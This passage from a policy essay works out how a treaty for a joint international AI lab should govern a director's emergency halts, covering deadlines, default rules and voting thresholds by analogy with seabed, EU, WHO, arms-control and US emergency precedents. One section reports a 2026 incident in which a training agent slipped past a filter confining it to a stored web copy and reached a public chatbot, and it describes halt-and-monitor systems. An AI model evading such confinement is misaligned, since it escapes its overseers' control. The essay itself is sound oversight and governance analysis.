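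Some lawyers think the EU mislabelled its freeze on Russian assets in a similar way. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze remained primarily a foreign policy measure, although the Council adopted it under an economic power. Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) calls it a legal workaround. The label mattered because it removed the need for unanimous renewal. The Russian central bank has challenged the regulation in the EU's General Court, but the challenge does not by itself suspend it.

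In that case, a large majority of governments chose the label, whereas a joint lab's director would choose it alone, though five states could overrule the choice. Still, a joint lab would need someone to settle such disputes faster than a court. The panel could do this, and it would have several days, because every emergency order takes effect at once and its type makes no difference until the seventh day.

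Even an accurate label can lead to the wrong default. If the director halts a model that protects the members' power grids, leaving it off may let attackers in, so a rule that continues every "halt" by default would favour the more dangerous outcome. The panel could instead judge the danger in each case, but the states could dispute its judgment just as they could dispute a vague trigger. The treaty would be more predictable if it listed the specific orders that continue by default, such as halting the training of an unreleased model, and let every other order lapse.

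Critics also fear that a director could close the lab with an endless halt. Kreilinger describes the asset freeze as temporary but possibly indefinite, and a halt without an end date could be the same. If it lasted for months, engineers would leave and private backers might withdraw their money, so a long halt can do irreversible damage too. Supporters of matching reply that five states can end a halt at any time. Under the sample clause, if the council remains undecided, work may also resume in isolation after sixty days at most, provided the machines pass inspection. The clause covers only individual training runs, so the director could not use it to shut the whole laboratory in one order.

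The director could still stop each new run with a fresh halt. To prevent this, the treaty could allow the director, say, ninety days of unconfirmed halts a year. Once the director had used these up, any further halt would expire after seven days unless the council confirmed it. But several real alarms in a year would use up the allowance as quickly as false ones, so the council would need the power to renew it by vote.

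## How long states should have to decide

The seven and thirty days in the sample clause were only illustrations. The founders of a joint lab will have to set the actual deadlines, either for when an unconfirmed order lapses or, under automatic continuation, for when states must vote on revocation. If the period is too short, governments vote before they understand the evidence or fail to vote at all, and if it is too long, the director governs alone in the meantime. The clearest warning comes from an organisation whose ninety-day limit was both too short and too long.

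### Ninety days at the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside any country's jurisdiction. A Council of 36 member states supervises the companies that hold its contracts, and a Secretary-General heads its staff. If a company's activities cause or threaten serious harm to the marine environment, Regulation 33 of the exploration rules (International Seabed Authority, 2013) requires the Secretary-General to take immediate temporary measures. A commission of experts then recommends what else to do, and the Council can issue emergency orders of its own.

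The temporary measures remain in effect for "no longer than 90 days, or until the Council decides" what to do at its next regular session or at a special one. This could mean that the measures end on the ninetieth day even if the Council has not met, which is automatic lapse. It could also mean that they last until the Council decides, however long that takes, which is close to automatic continuation. The words "no longer than" support the first reading, but the mention of the next regular session fits the second better, because the Council often goes more than ninety days without meeting. Between March 2023 and March 2024, the gaps between its sessions were 101, 101 and 131 days.

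The wording mattered little until 23 November 2023, when Greenpeace began a protest around the MV Coco in the Pacific. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc (NORI), which holds an exploration contract, was using the ship to study the effects of a mining test it had run the year before. Two days into the protest, four activists climbed aboard, and others in small boats blocked the spot where the crew launched an underwater vehicle. NORI complained to the Secretary-General, Michael Lodge, who asked Greenpeace for its account on 26 November and received it the next day.

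Lodge acted within hours of that answer. In the International Seabed Authority's *Notification of immediate measures of a temporary nature* (2023), dated 27 November, he called on the protesters to stay 500 metres from the ship, those already aboard to stop interfering, and both sides to report to him daily. He copied the ninety-day sentence from the regulation without saying which reading he took.

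According to the International Seabed Authority's *Interim Report on the Immediate Measures of the Secretary-General of the Authority* (2023), Greenpeace answered on 28 November that the measures were "void". It sent no daily reports. NORI had meanwhile gone to court in Amsterdam, and within three days it obtained a ruling that ordered the activists off the ship but let the protest around it continue. The small boats stayed until 4 December, when Lodge told the Council that his measures had been insufficient and invited it to consider further steps. Greenpeace left shortly afterwards.

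The Council had closed its autumn session on 8 November 2023 and did not meet again until 18 March 2024. Lodge's ninety days ended on 25 February, so if that was the maximum, his measures lapsed 22 days before the Council met. The expert commission's session began on 4 March, which was also too late. The regulation allowed for a special session, but the Council did not hold one. The International Seabed Authority's *Immediate measures issued by the Secretary-General on 27 November 2023* (2023) summarises a joint statement that the Council's president and vice-presidents issued on 15 December. They asked Greenpeace not to disrupt NORI's work again and put the matter on the March agenda, but they could not confirm or revoke the measures on behalf of the Council's 36 member states.

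### The debate in March

The Council finally discussed the measures on 22 March, with 34 of its 36 members present. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 18–29 March 2024* (2024) records a split over whether Regulation 33 applied at all. The Netherlands, where the Greenpeace ship was registered, argued that the protest had posed no danger to the marine environment, so Lodge had exceeded or misused his powers. Germany, Chile and Costa Rica agreed. Russia called his response practical and reasonable, and China thought he had a duty to act. Portugal complained that he had relied on a first impression.

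Lodge's report, the International Seabed Authority's *Incidents in the NORI-D contract area of the Clarion Clipperton Zone* (2024), invited the Council only to "take note" of its content. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the Council did so after a lengthy discussion. It neither endorsed nor rejected the measures, which in the terms used for the joint lab was a failure to decide. If the looser reading of Regulation 33 is correct, the measures may have remained in force after the debate, unless taking note counts as deciding to do nothing. The question didn't need to be settled because the protesters had been gone for more than three months.

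The ninety-day period therefore ended before the Council's March session, yet it was about thirteen times as long as the seven days between Lodge's measures and Greenpeace's departure. No other length would have solved both problems. A period of 120 days would have reached the March session, but members would then have been voting on a protest that had ended in early December. Ten days would have matched the incident but run out even longer before the Council met. The Authority lacked a rule requiring the Council to meet whenever an emergency measure was issued.

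In other respects the case is only loosely comparable to a joint lab. Greenpeace was an outsider that denied Lodge had any authority over it, and Lodge later wrote that he had not meant to impose "orders" on anyone, whereas a lab director would be instructing the lab's own staff. Most Council members lost nothing while the measures were in force, but a joint lab's members would have idle machines and so a reason to ask for an early meeting. Still, any council that meets two or three times a year would have the same calendar problem.

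### Twenty-four hours and three months

EU law sets a much shorter deadline for decisions on failing banks. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, can adopt a scheme to sell or restructure a large eurozone bank. Under Article 18 of Regulation 806/2014, the European Commission then has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to its discretionary parts. During the first twelve hours it can also propose that the Council of the EU object, for instance because the scheme does not serve the public interest. The scheme can enter into force only if neither objects within the 24 hours. The ministers in the Council can therefore let the scheme through by staying silent, but the Commission has to endorse it, because the Court of Justice held in 2024 that a scheme has no binding effect until the Commission does so.

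A day is enough because most of the work is done earlier. The Board prepares plans for individual banks years before they fail, and a Commission representative attends its meetings as an observer. When Banco Popular failed in June 2017, the Board adopted its scheme and the Commission endorsed it on the same day. The deadline for banks also runs before the measure takes effect, whereas a director's order is already in force while the states deliberate, so a joint lab has less need to hurry. It could still prepare in the same way, with each government keeping a technical liaison at the lab who already knew the cluster and the evaluators. Governments would then not have to spend the first days after a halt learning what an evaluation is.

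The World Health Organization uses a longer period. During an international health emergency, its Director-General can issue temporary recommendations to states, for example on travel or vaccination. Under Article 15 of the International Health Regulations, these expire after three months, but the Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time after hearing from a committee of experts. States don't vote on the extensions. The recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly (the annual meeting of member states) after the Director-General declares the emergency, but the organization has not kept to this limit in practice. The Director-General declared polio an emergency in May 2014, so the limit fell in May 2015, but the Director-General was still extending the recommendations in 2025.

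| Clock | Is the measure already in force? | Who has to act | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority, 90 days | Yes | Council of 36 states | It lapses or continues, depending on the reading |
| EU bank scheme, 24 hours | No | Commission, and ministers if it asks them | Ministers' silence lets it through, but it still needs the Commission's endorsement |
| WHO recommendations, three months | Yes | Director-General | They lapse |

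The three-month period therefore prompts the Director-General to review the matter but does not limit how long the official can act without the states. Governments may tolerate this mainly because the recommendations do not bind them. In a joint lab, the same arrangement would let the director prolong a binding halt indefinitely through repeated short extensions. MIRI's thirty-day period does set a limit, because only the Executive Council can extend it.

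### How long OpenAI needed

None of these bodies had to work out what an AI model had done and whether it could do it again, as OpenAI did in September 2026. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter that was supposed to confine it to a stored copy of the web and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The halt had no end date and was to last until engineers had verified that the gap was closed and carried out further attack tests. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as promising to resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards.

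According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause ended on 1 October, after eleven days. A seven-day confirmation period would have run out on 27 September, before the tests were finished. On 28 September, OpenAI was still setting out what evidence a restart should require. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated that day, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues.

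Eleven days may be a little short. After its models were involved in a cyberattack on the start-up Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that in mid-August many jobs involving its upcoming Astra model were still waiting for more secure systems and that its largest planned run remained on hold. But a council can confirm a halt as soon as it knows that the flaw is real, which is usually before the repair is finished. OpenAI was also a single company that didn't answer to foreign ministries and had commercial reasons to restart, so its pauses show roughly how long the engineering took, but not how long diplomacy would take.

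Stopping the machines is quick by comparison. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself breaks down. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging the behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the default is to halt. If everyone meets these targets, a dangerous run stops about an hour after the monitors flag it.

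### Adding up the steps

The length of a confirmation period should follow from what has to happen in it. If n is the time for notice, e the time to gather technical evidence, c the time for capitals to reach a position and instruct their delegates, v the time for the vote and r a reserve for things that go wrong, then the period T should satisfy

T ≥ n + e + c + v + r.

Notice takes hours if every government keeps a duty officer. Evidence took OpenAI eleven days in September. The vote itself takes a day at most. The hardest number to estimate is c, and the one figure from the MV Coco case is discouraging. Lodge first wrote to the Netherlands on 26 November and repeated his request for action several times, stressing the urgency. The formal reply arrived on 15 December, 19 days after his first letter. The Dutch government had raised the matter with Greenpeace in the meantime. It may have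 wanted to wait for the Amsterdam court, and it thought Lodge had no power to issue the measures. A member of a joint lab would probably answer faster when its own machines were idle, but the Dutch government took this long even though it was well staffed and anybody could understand the protest from a video.

Some steps can overlap. Experts in the capitals can read raw logs while the evaluators are still writing their report, provided the treaty gives the experts access from the start. Ministers can use the first week to discuss what they would do if the flaw turned out to be real. Overlapping these steps is better than extending the deadline because it shortens the period of uncertainty.

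The founders might be tempted to set the period by the typical government, which would be a mistake. Suppose six of the nine states would confirm the halt once their experts had read the report, and each has a 70 percent chance of being ready by the deadline. Confirmation needs five votes, so at least five of those six must be ready. If their delays are independent, the chance of that is

6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.42.

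So an order that two-thirds of the council supports would lapse more often than not. The chance of confirmation rises to 89 percent at 90 percent readiness and to 97 percent at 95 percent readiness. Under automatic continuation, delays would instead help an unjustified order survive, because six opponents would need to be ready in time to revoke it. But the delays won't be independent, since a late report from the evaluators would hold up all nine governments at once, which is another reason to give the report its own deadline.

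The treaty must also specify when the decision period begins. If it begins when the states receive the full evidence, a director can postpone the vote by withholding evidence. Starting the period when the director signs the order is safer. Under automatic lapse, a director who is slow to report would then have less time to win votes. Under automatic continuation, the director might still gain from reporting slowly, but doing so would not postpone the revocation vote.

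### A timetable for the halted run

These estimates add up to 21 days for the run that the director halted at 2 a.m. on a Saturday: eleven for notice and evidence, seven for the capitals, and three for the vote and the reserve.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0, Saturday, 2 a.m. | The director halts the run, and duty officers in nine capitals receive an alert within the hour |
| 2, Monday | The evaluators send a first report on what they saw and what they don't know, and open the logs to the governments' experts |
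| 4, Wednesday | The council meets by secure link and may already confirm or revoke |
| 11, Wednesday | The evaluators deliver the full report |
| 12 to 17 | Governments question the evaluators, settle their positions and instruct their delegates |
| 18, Wednesday | The council must vote |
| 20, Friday | The council votes again if the first vote produced no decision |
| 21, Saturday, 2 a.m. | The confirmation period ends |

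On the first Wednesday the council splits four to three with two abstentions, as before, but the two undecided governments now get a full report a week before they must vote. If they still abstain on day 18, they will find it much harder to blame their experts. The same table works under automatic continuation, except that the votes on days 18 and 20 become compulsory votes on revocation and nothing expires on day 21.

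September's incident at OpenAI would have fitted this timetable fairly well, because the company finished its tests around the day the full report would have been due. The two-week summer pause would not have fitted well, because the report would have had to describe unfinished work, though the engineers could have updated the council by day 18. A government as slow as the Netherlands was in 2023 would have missed the main vote by a day but been in time for the second. The sample clause gave a halt thirty days, which would leave nine days to spare. That seems reasonable for a lab with more members or with delegates who need parliamentary approval.

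Twenty-one days would be far too long for some other orders. When the director diverts chips to urgent work, states can judge the priorities without a forensic investigation, so e is only a day or two and a week may be enough.

### Early votes and late votes

A council that votes early has to rely on limited evidence. Lodge based his measures on NORI's letters, photographs and videos and one reply from Greenpeace. He told the Council, correctly, that there had not been time for a full inquiry, and his critics faulted him for acting without one. If the Council had met in the first week of December, it would have had little more evidence than he did.

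By March the facts were much clearer. A court had ruled, and Dutch inspectors had examined the protest and found that the kayaks at the ship's stern created no safety hazard. Yet members were probably no closer to agreement than they would have been in December. Nauru, which sponsors NORI, wanted a permanent safety zone around such ships, and the Netherlands wanted no further action. The emergency was over, and the argument had moved on to the powers of the Secretary-General and the right to protest at sea. Waiting can improve the evidence, but it can also lead states to judge the official who issued an order instead of the order itself.

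How long states should wait depends on the order, but the earlier illustrative losses give a rough idea. Restarting a dangerous model meant a loss of 100 units, and idling a harmless one meant a loss of 10. Suppose the 10 units accumulate evenly over twenty days, at half a unit a day. Moving the decisive vote from day 4 to day 18 then adds a loss of 7 units if the model is harmless. If 60 percent of halts are justified, the expected loss from waiting is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 units. Waiting is worthwhile if better evidence lowers the chance of wrongly restarting a dangerous model by more than 2.8 ÷ (0.6 × 100), or just under five percentage points, and the evidence in a full technical report should easily lower it by that much.

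For an order that cut public services off from a model, the larger loss came from wrongly withholding access (50 units) rather than wrongly restoring it (10). Waiting fourteen more days would add a loss of 35 units if the order was unjustified, or 14 in expectation. Even perfect evidence would reduce the expected loss by at most 0.6 × 10 = 6. The council should therefore vote on such an order on the first Wednesday with whatever evidence it has. The calculation ignores the director's power to withdraw a mistaken order early, which reduces the loss from waiting in both cases, but withdrawal would have to be very prompt and very reliable to reverse the result for this order.

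An early vote need not be final. If five friendly governments confirm the halt on day 4 without reading anything, the treaty could make that confirmation last only until the compulsory vote on day 18. An early revocation is riskier, because it restarts the model and a second vote may come too late. Founders worried about this could provide that a revoked halt on training ends only after the evaluators deliver their first report. Under the timetable, this would delay the restart by at most two days, and training would not resume before governments had seen any evidence.

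Judging the director's conduct can wait longer than either vote. In March 2024 the Seabed Authority considered questions such as whether the trigger covered the incident. Such questions are worth answering even long after the order has ended, because the answers will apply to the next emergency. A joint lab could leave them to the first ordinary session after the order ends and ask the council to rule on them rather than just take note.

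### Remote votes, compulsory sessions and missing quorums

Delays caused by travel are the easiest to remove. When the pandemic closed its chamber in March 2020, the UN Security Council began voting by email, gave members 24 hours to vote, and adopted resolutions within weeks. The Seabed Authority's Council held no session between February 2020 and December 2021. If its Secretary-General had taken temporary measures in the spring of 2020, they would have expired after ninety days, more than a year before the members next met.

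Remote votes are a particular problem for a joint lab, since the director may have issued the order because a model got onto the outside network. Governments might not trust messages or votes sent over that network. They could send votes through their embassies' encrypted lines and confirm them by telephone with someone whose voice the chair knows. It would be better still for each state to keep a delegate in the city where the lab has its headquarters. The council could then meet in person within hours and would need secure lines only for instructions from home.

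Some organisations also take urgent decisions by a silence procedure, in which the chair circulates a draft and it passes unless a member objects before a deadline. This is fast, but it would undo the choice of default. In a lab with automatic lapse, a chair could circulate a draft confirmation on Friday evening, and if no government replied by Sunday, the council would have confirmed an order without a vote. A single objection would stop the draft, so one state could also block a confirmation that five supported. The emergency clause should require decisions to be made by votes that governments actually cast.

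Compulsory sessions address the other half of the Seabed Authority's problem. Regulation 33 mentions a special session, but someone has to request it, and once the protesters had left, nobody had much reason to bring 36 delegations to Kingston. In a joint lab, signing an emergency order could automatically schedule meetings for days 4 and 18, with no request or agenda vote. If the director withdrew the order, any remaining meetings would be cancelled, so the lab would pay for an emergency session only while an order was in force.

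Even a compulsory session can fail if the treaty sets a quorum and too few members come. The quorum should count members who take part remotely, and the second meeting, on day 20, is a fallback if the first lacks a quorum. By then every government will have known the date for almost three weeks. If too few members attend again, the default must apply.

If the incident has cut communications with several capitals, leaving their governments unable to take part, the clock could stop until the lines are working again. But under automatic lapse, a director who wanted to keep a halt in force would have an incentive to report broken lines. Someone else, such as the council's chair, should therefore decide whether to stop the clock, and any pause should end automatically after perhaps a week.

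## How many votes should confirm or revoke an order

Nine delegates vote on day 18 of that timetable, and so far any five have been able to decide. Founders could choose another number, or different numbers for confirming and revoking an order. The effect of a threshold depends on whether orders lapse or continue by default, because requiring many votes to confirm an order works much like requiring few to revoke it. Existing thresholds range from a single state's objection to 85 percent of the votes, and some have worked in ways their drafters probably did not intend.

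### Two rules for weapons inspections

A state that suspects another of hiding chemical weapons can demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any site on the other's territory. Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision. The other members may stop the inspection only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

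The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) starts from the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours. Once inspectors are on site, the default is to continue. They send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and their work continues unless a majority of all Council members votes within 72 hours to stop it. If the inspectors themselves recommend stopping, they leave unless two-thirds of all Council members vote to keep them there.

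The table shows how many supporters each kind of inspection needs when every eligible member votes. For the chemical weapons case, it assumes both excluded states sit on the Council, which leaves 39 voters.

| Decision | If nobody votes | Votes that change this | Supporters the inspection needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: start | It goes ahead | 31 to stop it | 9 of 39 |
| Test ban: start | It does not happen | 30 to approve it | 30 of 51 |
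| Test ban: continue after the progress report | It continues | 26 to stop it | 26 of 51 |
| Test ban: continue against the inspectors' advice | It ends | 34 to prolong it | 34 of 51 |

A joint lab could use the rule in the last row. Revoking a halt might normally take five votes of nine, but if the evaluators recommended lifting it, the halt would end unless six states voted to keep it. The outcome would then depend on the technical evidence as well as the council's opinion. The test ban treaty also requires a separate vote, with 26 in favour, before inspectors can drill for radioactive samples, even though the rest of their work continues by default. A lab could likewise let a halt continue by default but require a vote before the director did anything more drastic to the model.

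### Why the test ban negotiators wanted thirty votes

Johnson's history of the test ban talks, *Unfinished Business* (2009), describes a long argument over "red light" and "green light" procedures. Inspections proceed under a red light procedure unless the council stops them, while a green light procedure requires the council's approval first. The chemical weapons talks had just settled on a red light procedure. During those talks, the discovery that Iraq had evaded nuclear inspectors before the 1991 war persuaded most governments to support strong inspection powers.

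Some of the same diplomats then negotiated the test ban, and several wanted to reopen the question. The United States pushed for quick access because some evidence of a nuclear test, such as aftershocks and short-lived radioactive gases, fades fast. China, India, Israel and Pakistan wanted inspections only as a last resort. China feared espionage and interference, and Israel worried that hostile neighbours would use inspections to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona.

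Iran's draft of February 1996 kept the red light for the first phase of an inspection, which would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop it. In May the chair of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a green light, which required a simple majority to approve an inspection. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, replied that launching an inspection was a matter of substance and so needed a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. Johnson reports that China feared the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the council, and that Sha said China could not sign the treaty without the two-thirds rule. Sha later lowered his demand to three-fifths. China and the United States settled on 30 votes, which was the only substantive change to Ramaker's final draft.

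The 30-vote requirement therefore came from a bargain about who would probably sit on the council, not from an assessment of the harm that a missed test or a needless inspection might do. The negotiators dealt with the danger of delay separately, by requiring inspectors to arrive within six days of the request. *Article IV*, FAS's analysis of the treaty, likewise presents the 30 votes as the compromise that allowed the negotiators to conclude the treaty.

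Neither procedure has been tested in practice. The test ban treaty is not in force because all 44 states on a fixed list must ratify it first, as Chalmers and Wingo (2024) explain in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The chemical weapons treaty has been in force since 1997, but Tucker (2002) found in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that no state had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites in Syria instead of requesting an inspection. Greengarden still called such a request "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and no state appears to have made one since.

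The voting rule is unlikely to be the reason. In a fictional case from Tucker's workshop, the United States demands an inspection and the Council meets, but opponents of the inspection cannot find enough votes to stop it. Tucker points instead to politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return.

A joint lab's director would probably issue emergency orders more often than states request inspections, because a director has no territory that others could inspect in retaliation. Under both treaties, a state makes the request, and the organisation's director-general only checks the paperwork and sends the team. The requesting state risks its reputation on the accusation, which presumably discourages weak ones. No government vouches for a director's order before it takes effect. Founders who admire the chemical weapons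 rule should therefore hesitate to copy its threshold, which would let three supporters in a council of nine keep any order in force.

### Fines that ministers could hardly stop

The European Union went further than most in making a measure hard to reject. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP. In November 2003, finance ministers did not reach the qualified majority needed to step up the deficit procedure against France and Germany. After the debt crisis, a 2011 regulation reversed the voting rule. If the ministers find that a euro country has not acted on its deficit, the European Commission recommends a fine, normally 0.2 percent of GDP. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro countries rejects it within ten days.

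This is reverse qualified majority voting, and it makes the Commission's recommendation hard to overturn. In 2016, Germany, the Netherlands and Austria together had about 37 percent of the population of the euro countries other than Spain. The other countries would have fallen short of the 65 percent needed for a qualified majority, so those three could have upheld a fine on Spain against all the others.

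On 12 July 2016 the ministers decided that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. The normal fine would have been a little over two billion euros for Spain and about 360 million for Portugal. Both governments asked for leniency, which the regulation allows, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero. The ministers accepted this in August.

The reverse majority thus protected a decision not to punish anyone. Because the ministers could hardly have overturned a fine, the Commission in effect made the decision and took the political blame. A director whose orders take seven votes of nine to revoke might be in the same position. Governments that did not expect to win in the council would lobby the director before the order, and a director who depends on them for the budget or reappointment may not resist. The comparison between a fine and a halt is also weak in one respect,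 since Spain's deficit would have done no extra damage if the Commission had spent another week on its recommendation.

### How ending an American emergency came to need two-thirds

In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency alone and then use special powers from other laws. Congress could originally end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. A court case about immigration later led to a higher threshold for revocation.

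In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court struck down vetoes of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* explains that these vetoes changed the law without meeting the constitutional requirements of passage by both houses and presentation to the president for signature. In 1985, Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the vote needed to end an emergency against the president's wishes rose from a simple majority to two-thirds, as the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, notes. If every member votes, 146 of the 435 representatives or 34 of the 100 senators can now keep an emergency going by upholding the president's veto.

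A US national emergency expires every year, but the president alone can renew it. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2020) describes two further safeguards: a congressional review every six months and a fast-track procedure that lets a simple majority reach a final vote. Congress ignored the reviews for decades. Several attempts to end an emergency have since passed at least one house.

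| Emergency and year | House | Senate | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border wall, early 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Trump vetoed it, and the House failed to override, 248–181 |
| Border wall, autumn 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Trump vetoed it, and the Senate failed to override, 53–36 |
| Covid-19, 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Biden signed it |
| Canada tariffs, 2025 | No vote | 51–48 | It stalled in the House |
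| Canada tariffs, 2026 | 219–211 | Not yet voted in February | An expected veto |

In the first border wall case, opponents of the emergency had clear majorities in both houses but fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto in the House. The Covid emergency ended because Biden did not resist. According to CFR's analysis of the February 2026 House vote, *The House Votes to Rein In Trump’s Canada Tariffs* (2026), Trump would probably veto the resolution if the Senate also passed it.

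The Canada case also shows how a majority can avoid a vote that the law provides for. The fast-track procedure counts calendar days, so in March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for this purpose. A president can also avoid a vote by switching to a different law. *Why the Senate won’t vote to repeal new Canada tariffs* (Everett, 2026) reports that by September 2026, new tariffs on Canada rested on an almost century-old statute under which individual senators cannot force a vote. A joint lab should put both the voting threshold and the date of the vote in the treaty itself, where an ordinary majority of the council cannot change them.

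A simple majority can still protest. In June 2026 both houses of the US Congress passed a resolution against military action in Iran, by 50 votes to 48 in the Senate. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the resolution had "no significance". Global News' *U.S. Senate votes to block military action against Iran for 1st time* (2026) reports that it lacks the full force of law.

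Some legislators want to change the default instead of the threshold. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The president would willingly sign an approval, so the veto would no longer matter, and supporters of an emergency would need majorities in both houses instead of the third of one house needed to sustain a veto. A later draft from Rep. Roy's office, the *Article One Act* (2026), would also require Congress to pass a joint resolution for each renewal.

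A treaty might accidentally give the director a veto over revocation. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, for example, training resumes only after the technical teams present a safety case. If those teams work for the director, five states could vote to end a halt and then wait indefinitely for the director's own staff to write the safety case. The evaluators who prepare it should answer to the council, at least for that task. A court could also remove the check on the director's power but leave the power in place, as Chadha did with the president's. A treaty could avoid this by ending the director's emergency power if a court or tribunal strikes down the council's power to revoke.

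### One state against the council

The Iran snapback set the lowest threshold. Once a single state in the 2015 nuclear deal reported a serious breach, the Security Council had to vote within thirty days on a resolution to continue Iran's relief from UN sanctions. If no member proposed such a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one (Sievers and Daws 2020, *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme brings attention*). The sanctions would return if one permanent member vetoed the resolution or if it got fewer than nine votes.

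Diplomats called this reversing the veto. Ordinarily, Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions alone, but under the snapback, France, Britain or the United States could alone block further relief. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, objected in 2015 that other states might later use the same mechanism to get around an American veto. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, answered that any permanent member could veto a resolution that contained such a clause. So a state can lose its veto this way only if it agrees in advance, as it would by signing a joint lab's treaty.

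The clause left room for dispute about who could use it. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council's president took no action.

France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline by six months failed by the same count on 26 September. The sanctions returned when the thirty days ran out at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September.

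Four votes were too few in any case, so no veto decided this result. The default still mattered, because if the same nine members had instead proposed to restore the sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal. The snapback therefore let a majority prevail in 2025 over two members with vetoes. Founders should worry that it would have worked just as well for one permanent member that disagreed with the other 14.

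Galbraith defended letting a single state trigger the clause in this deal, which might not have come about otherwise, but thought that most future clauses should require more than one state. A joint lab's director would also act alone, and would be unelected, so it is more important that an ordinary majority of states can revoke the director's orders. Sievers and Daws describe how some UN sanctions committees, which normally decide by consensus, have occasionally used "negative consensus", in which a decision passes unless every member rejects it. Under that rule, a single state that liked the director's order could keep it in force forever.

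### Weighted votes

So far each state has had one vote. If members pay very different amounts towards a joint lab, they will probably want weighted votes. Suppose five members hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 votes, and confirming or revoking an order requires two-thirds of the total. In practice that means 70 votes, because every weight is a multiple of five.

The other four members have only 60 votes between them, so the largest member can block a confirmation under lapse or a revocation under continuation on its own. Only the largest member has this power here, whereas both members have it in a council of two that acts by consensus. A member with w percent of the votes can block alone whenever the threshold is above 100 − w percent, so a member with 40 percent can do so at any threshold above 60 percent.

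A two-thirds threshold also produces some odd results. The two largest members together have 65 votes, just short of the threshold, so they need the support of at least one other member. The member with 15 votes has no more influence than a member with 10, even if it paid 50% more for its votes, because swapping one for the other never changes whether a group of members reaches two-thirds.

High thresholds also mean that the default determines the outcome in far more cases. If all five members vote, they can split for and against an order in 32 ways. The table shows how many of these splits leave neither side with enough votes.

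| Votes needed to confirm or revoke | Can the largest member block alone? | Splits that the default decides |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | No | 4 of 32 |
| At least 60 | No | 6 of 32 |
| Two-thirds | Yes | 16 of 32 |

Real splits are not equally likely, since allies tend to vote together. Even so, moving from 60 votes to two-thirds nearly triples the number of splits in which the founders' choice of default decides the outcome. The two-thirds threshold also guards against only one kind of mistake. If a halt continues unless revoked, the threshold protects against a hasty restart, but it also lets one government keep the machines off against the wishes of all the others.

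Founders can prevent any one member from blocking a decision alone without changing the voting weights. One way is to set the threshold at 60 votes. Another is to adapt an EU treaty rule that normally requires at least four governments to form a blocking minority, so that three large countries cannot stop a decision because of their population alone. In this council, the treaty could let any four members acting together prevail, regardless of the fifth member's weight. The largest contributor would resist either change and might refuse to join without its veto.

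### Thresholds that rise with each renewal

A measure that a bare majority keeps renewing can become permanent. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a remedy. The executive could act alone for a week or two, after which a majority of the legislature could extend the emergency for about two months. The next extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and all later ones 80 percent. An emergency would therefore last only as long as a growing share of the opposition agreed that it was real.

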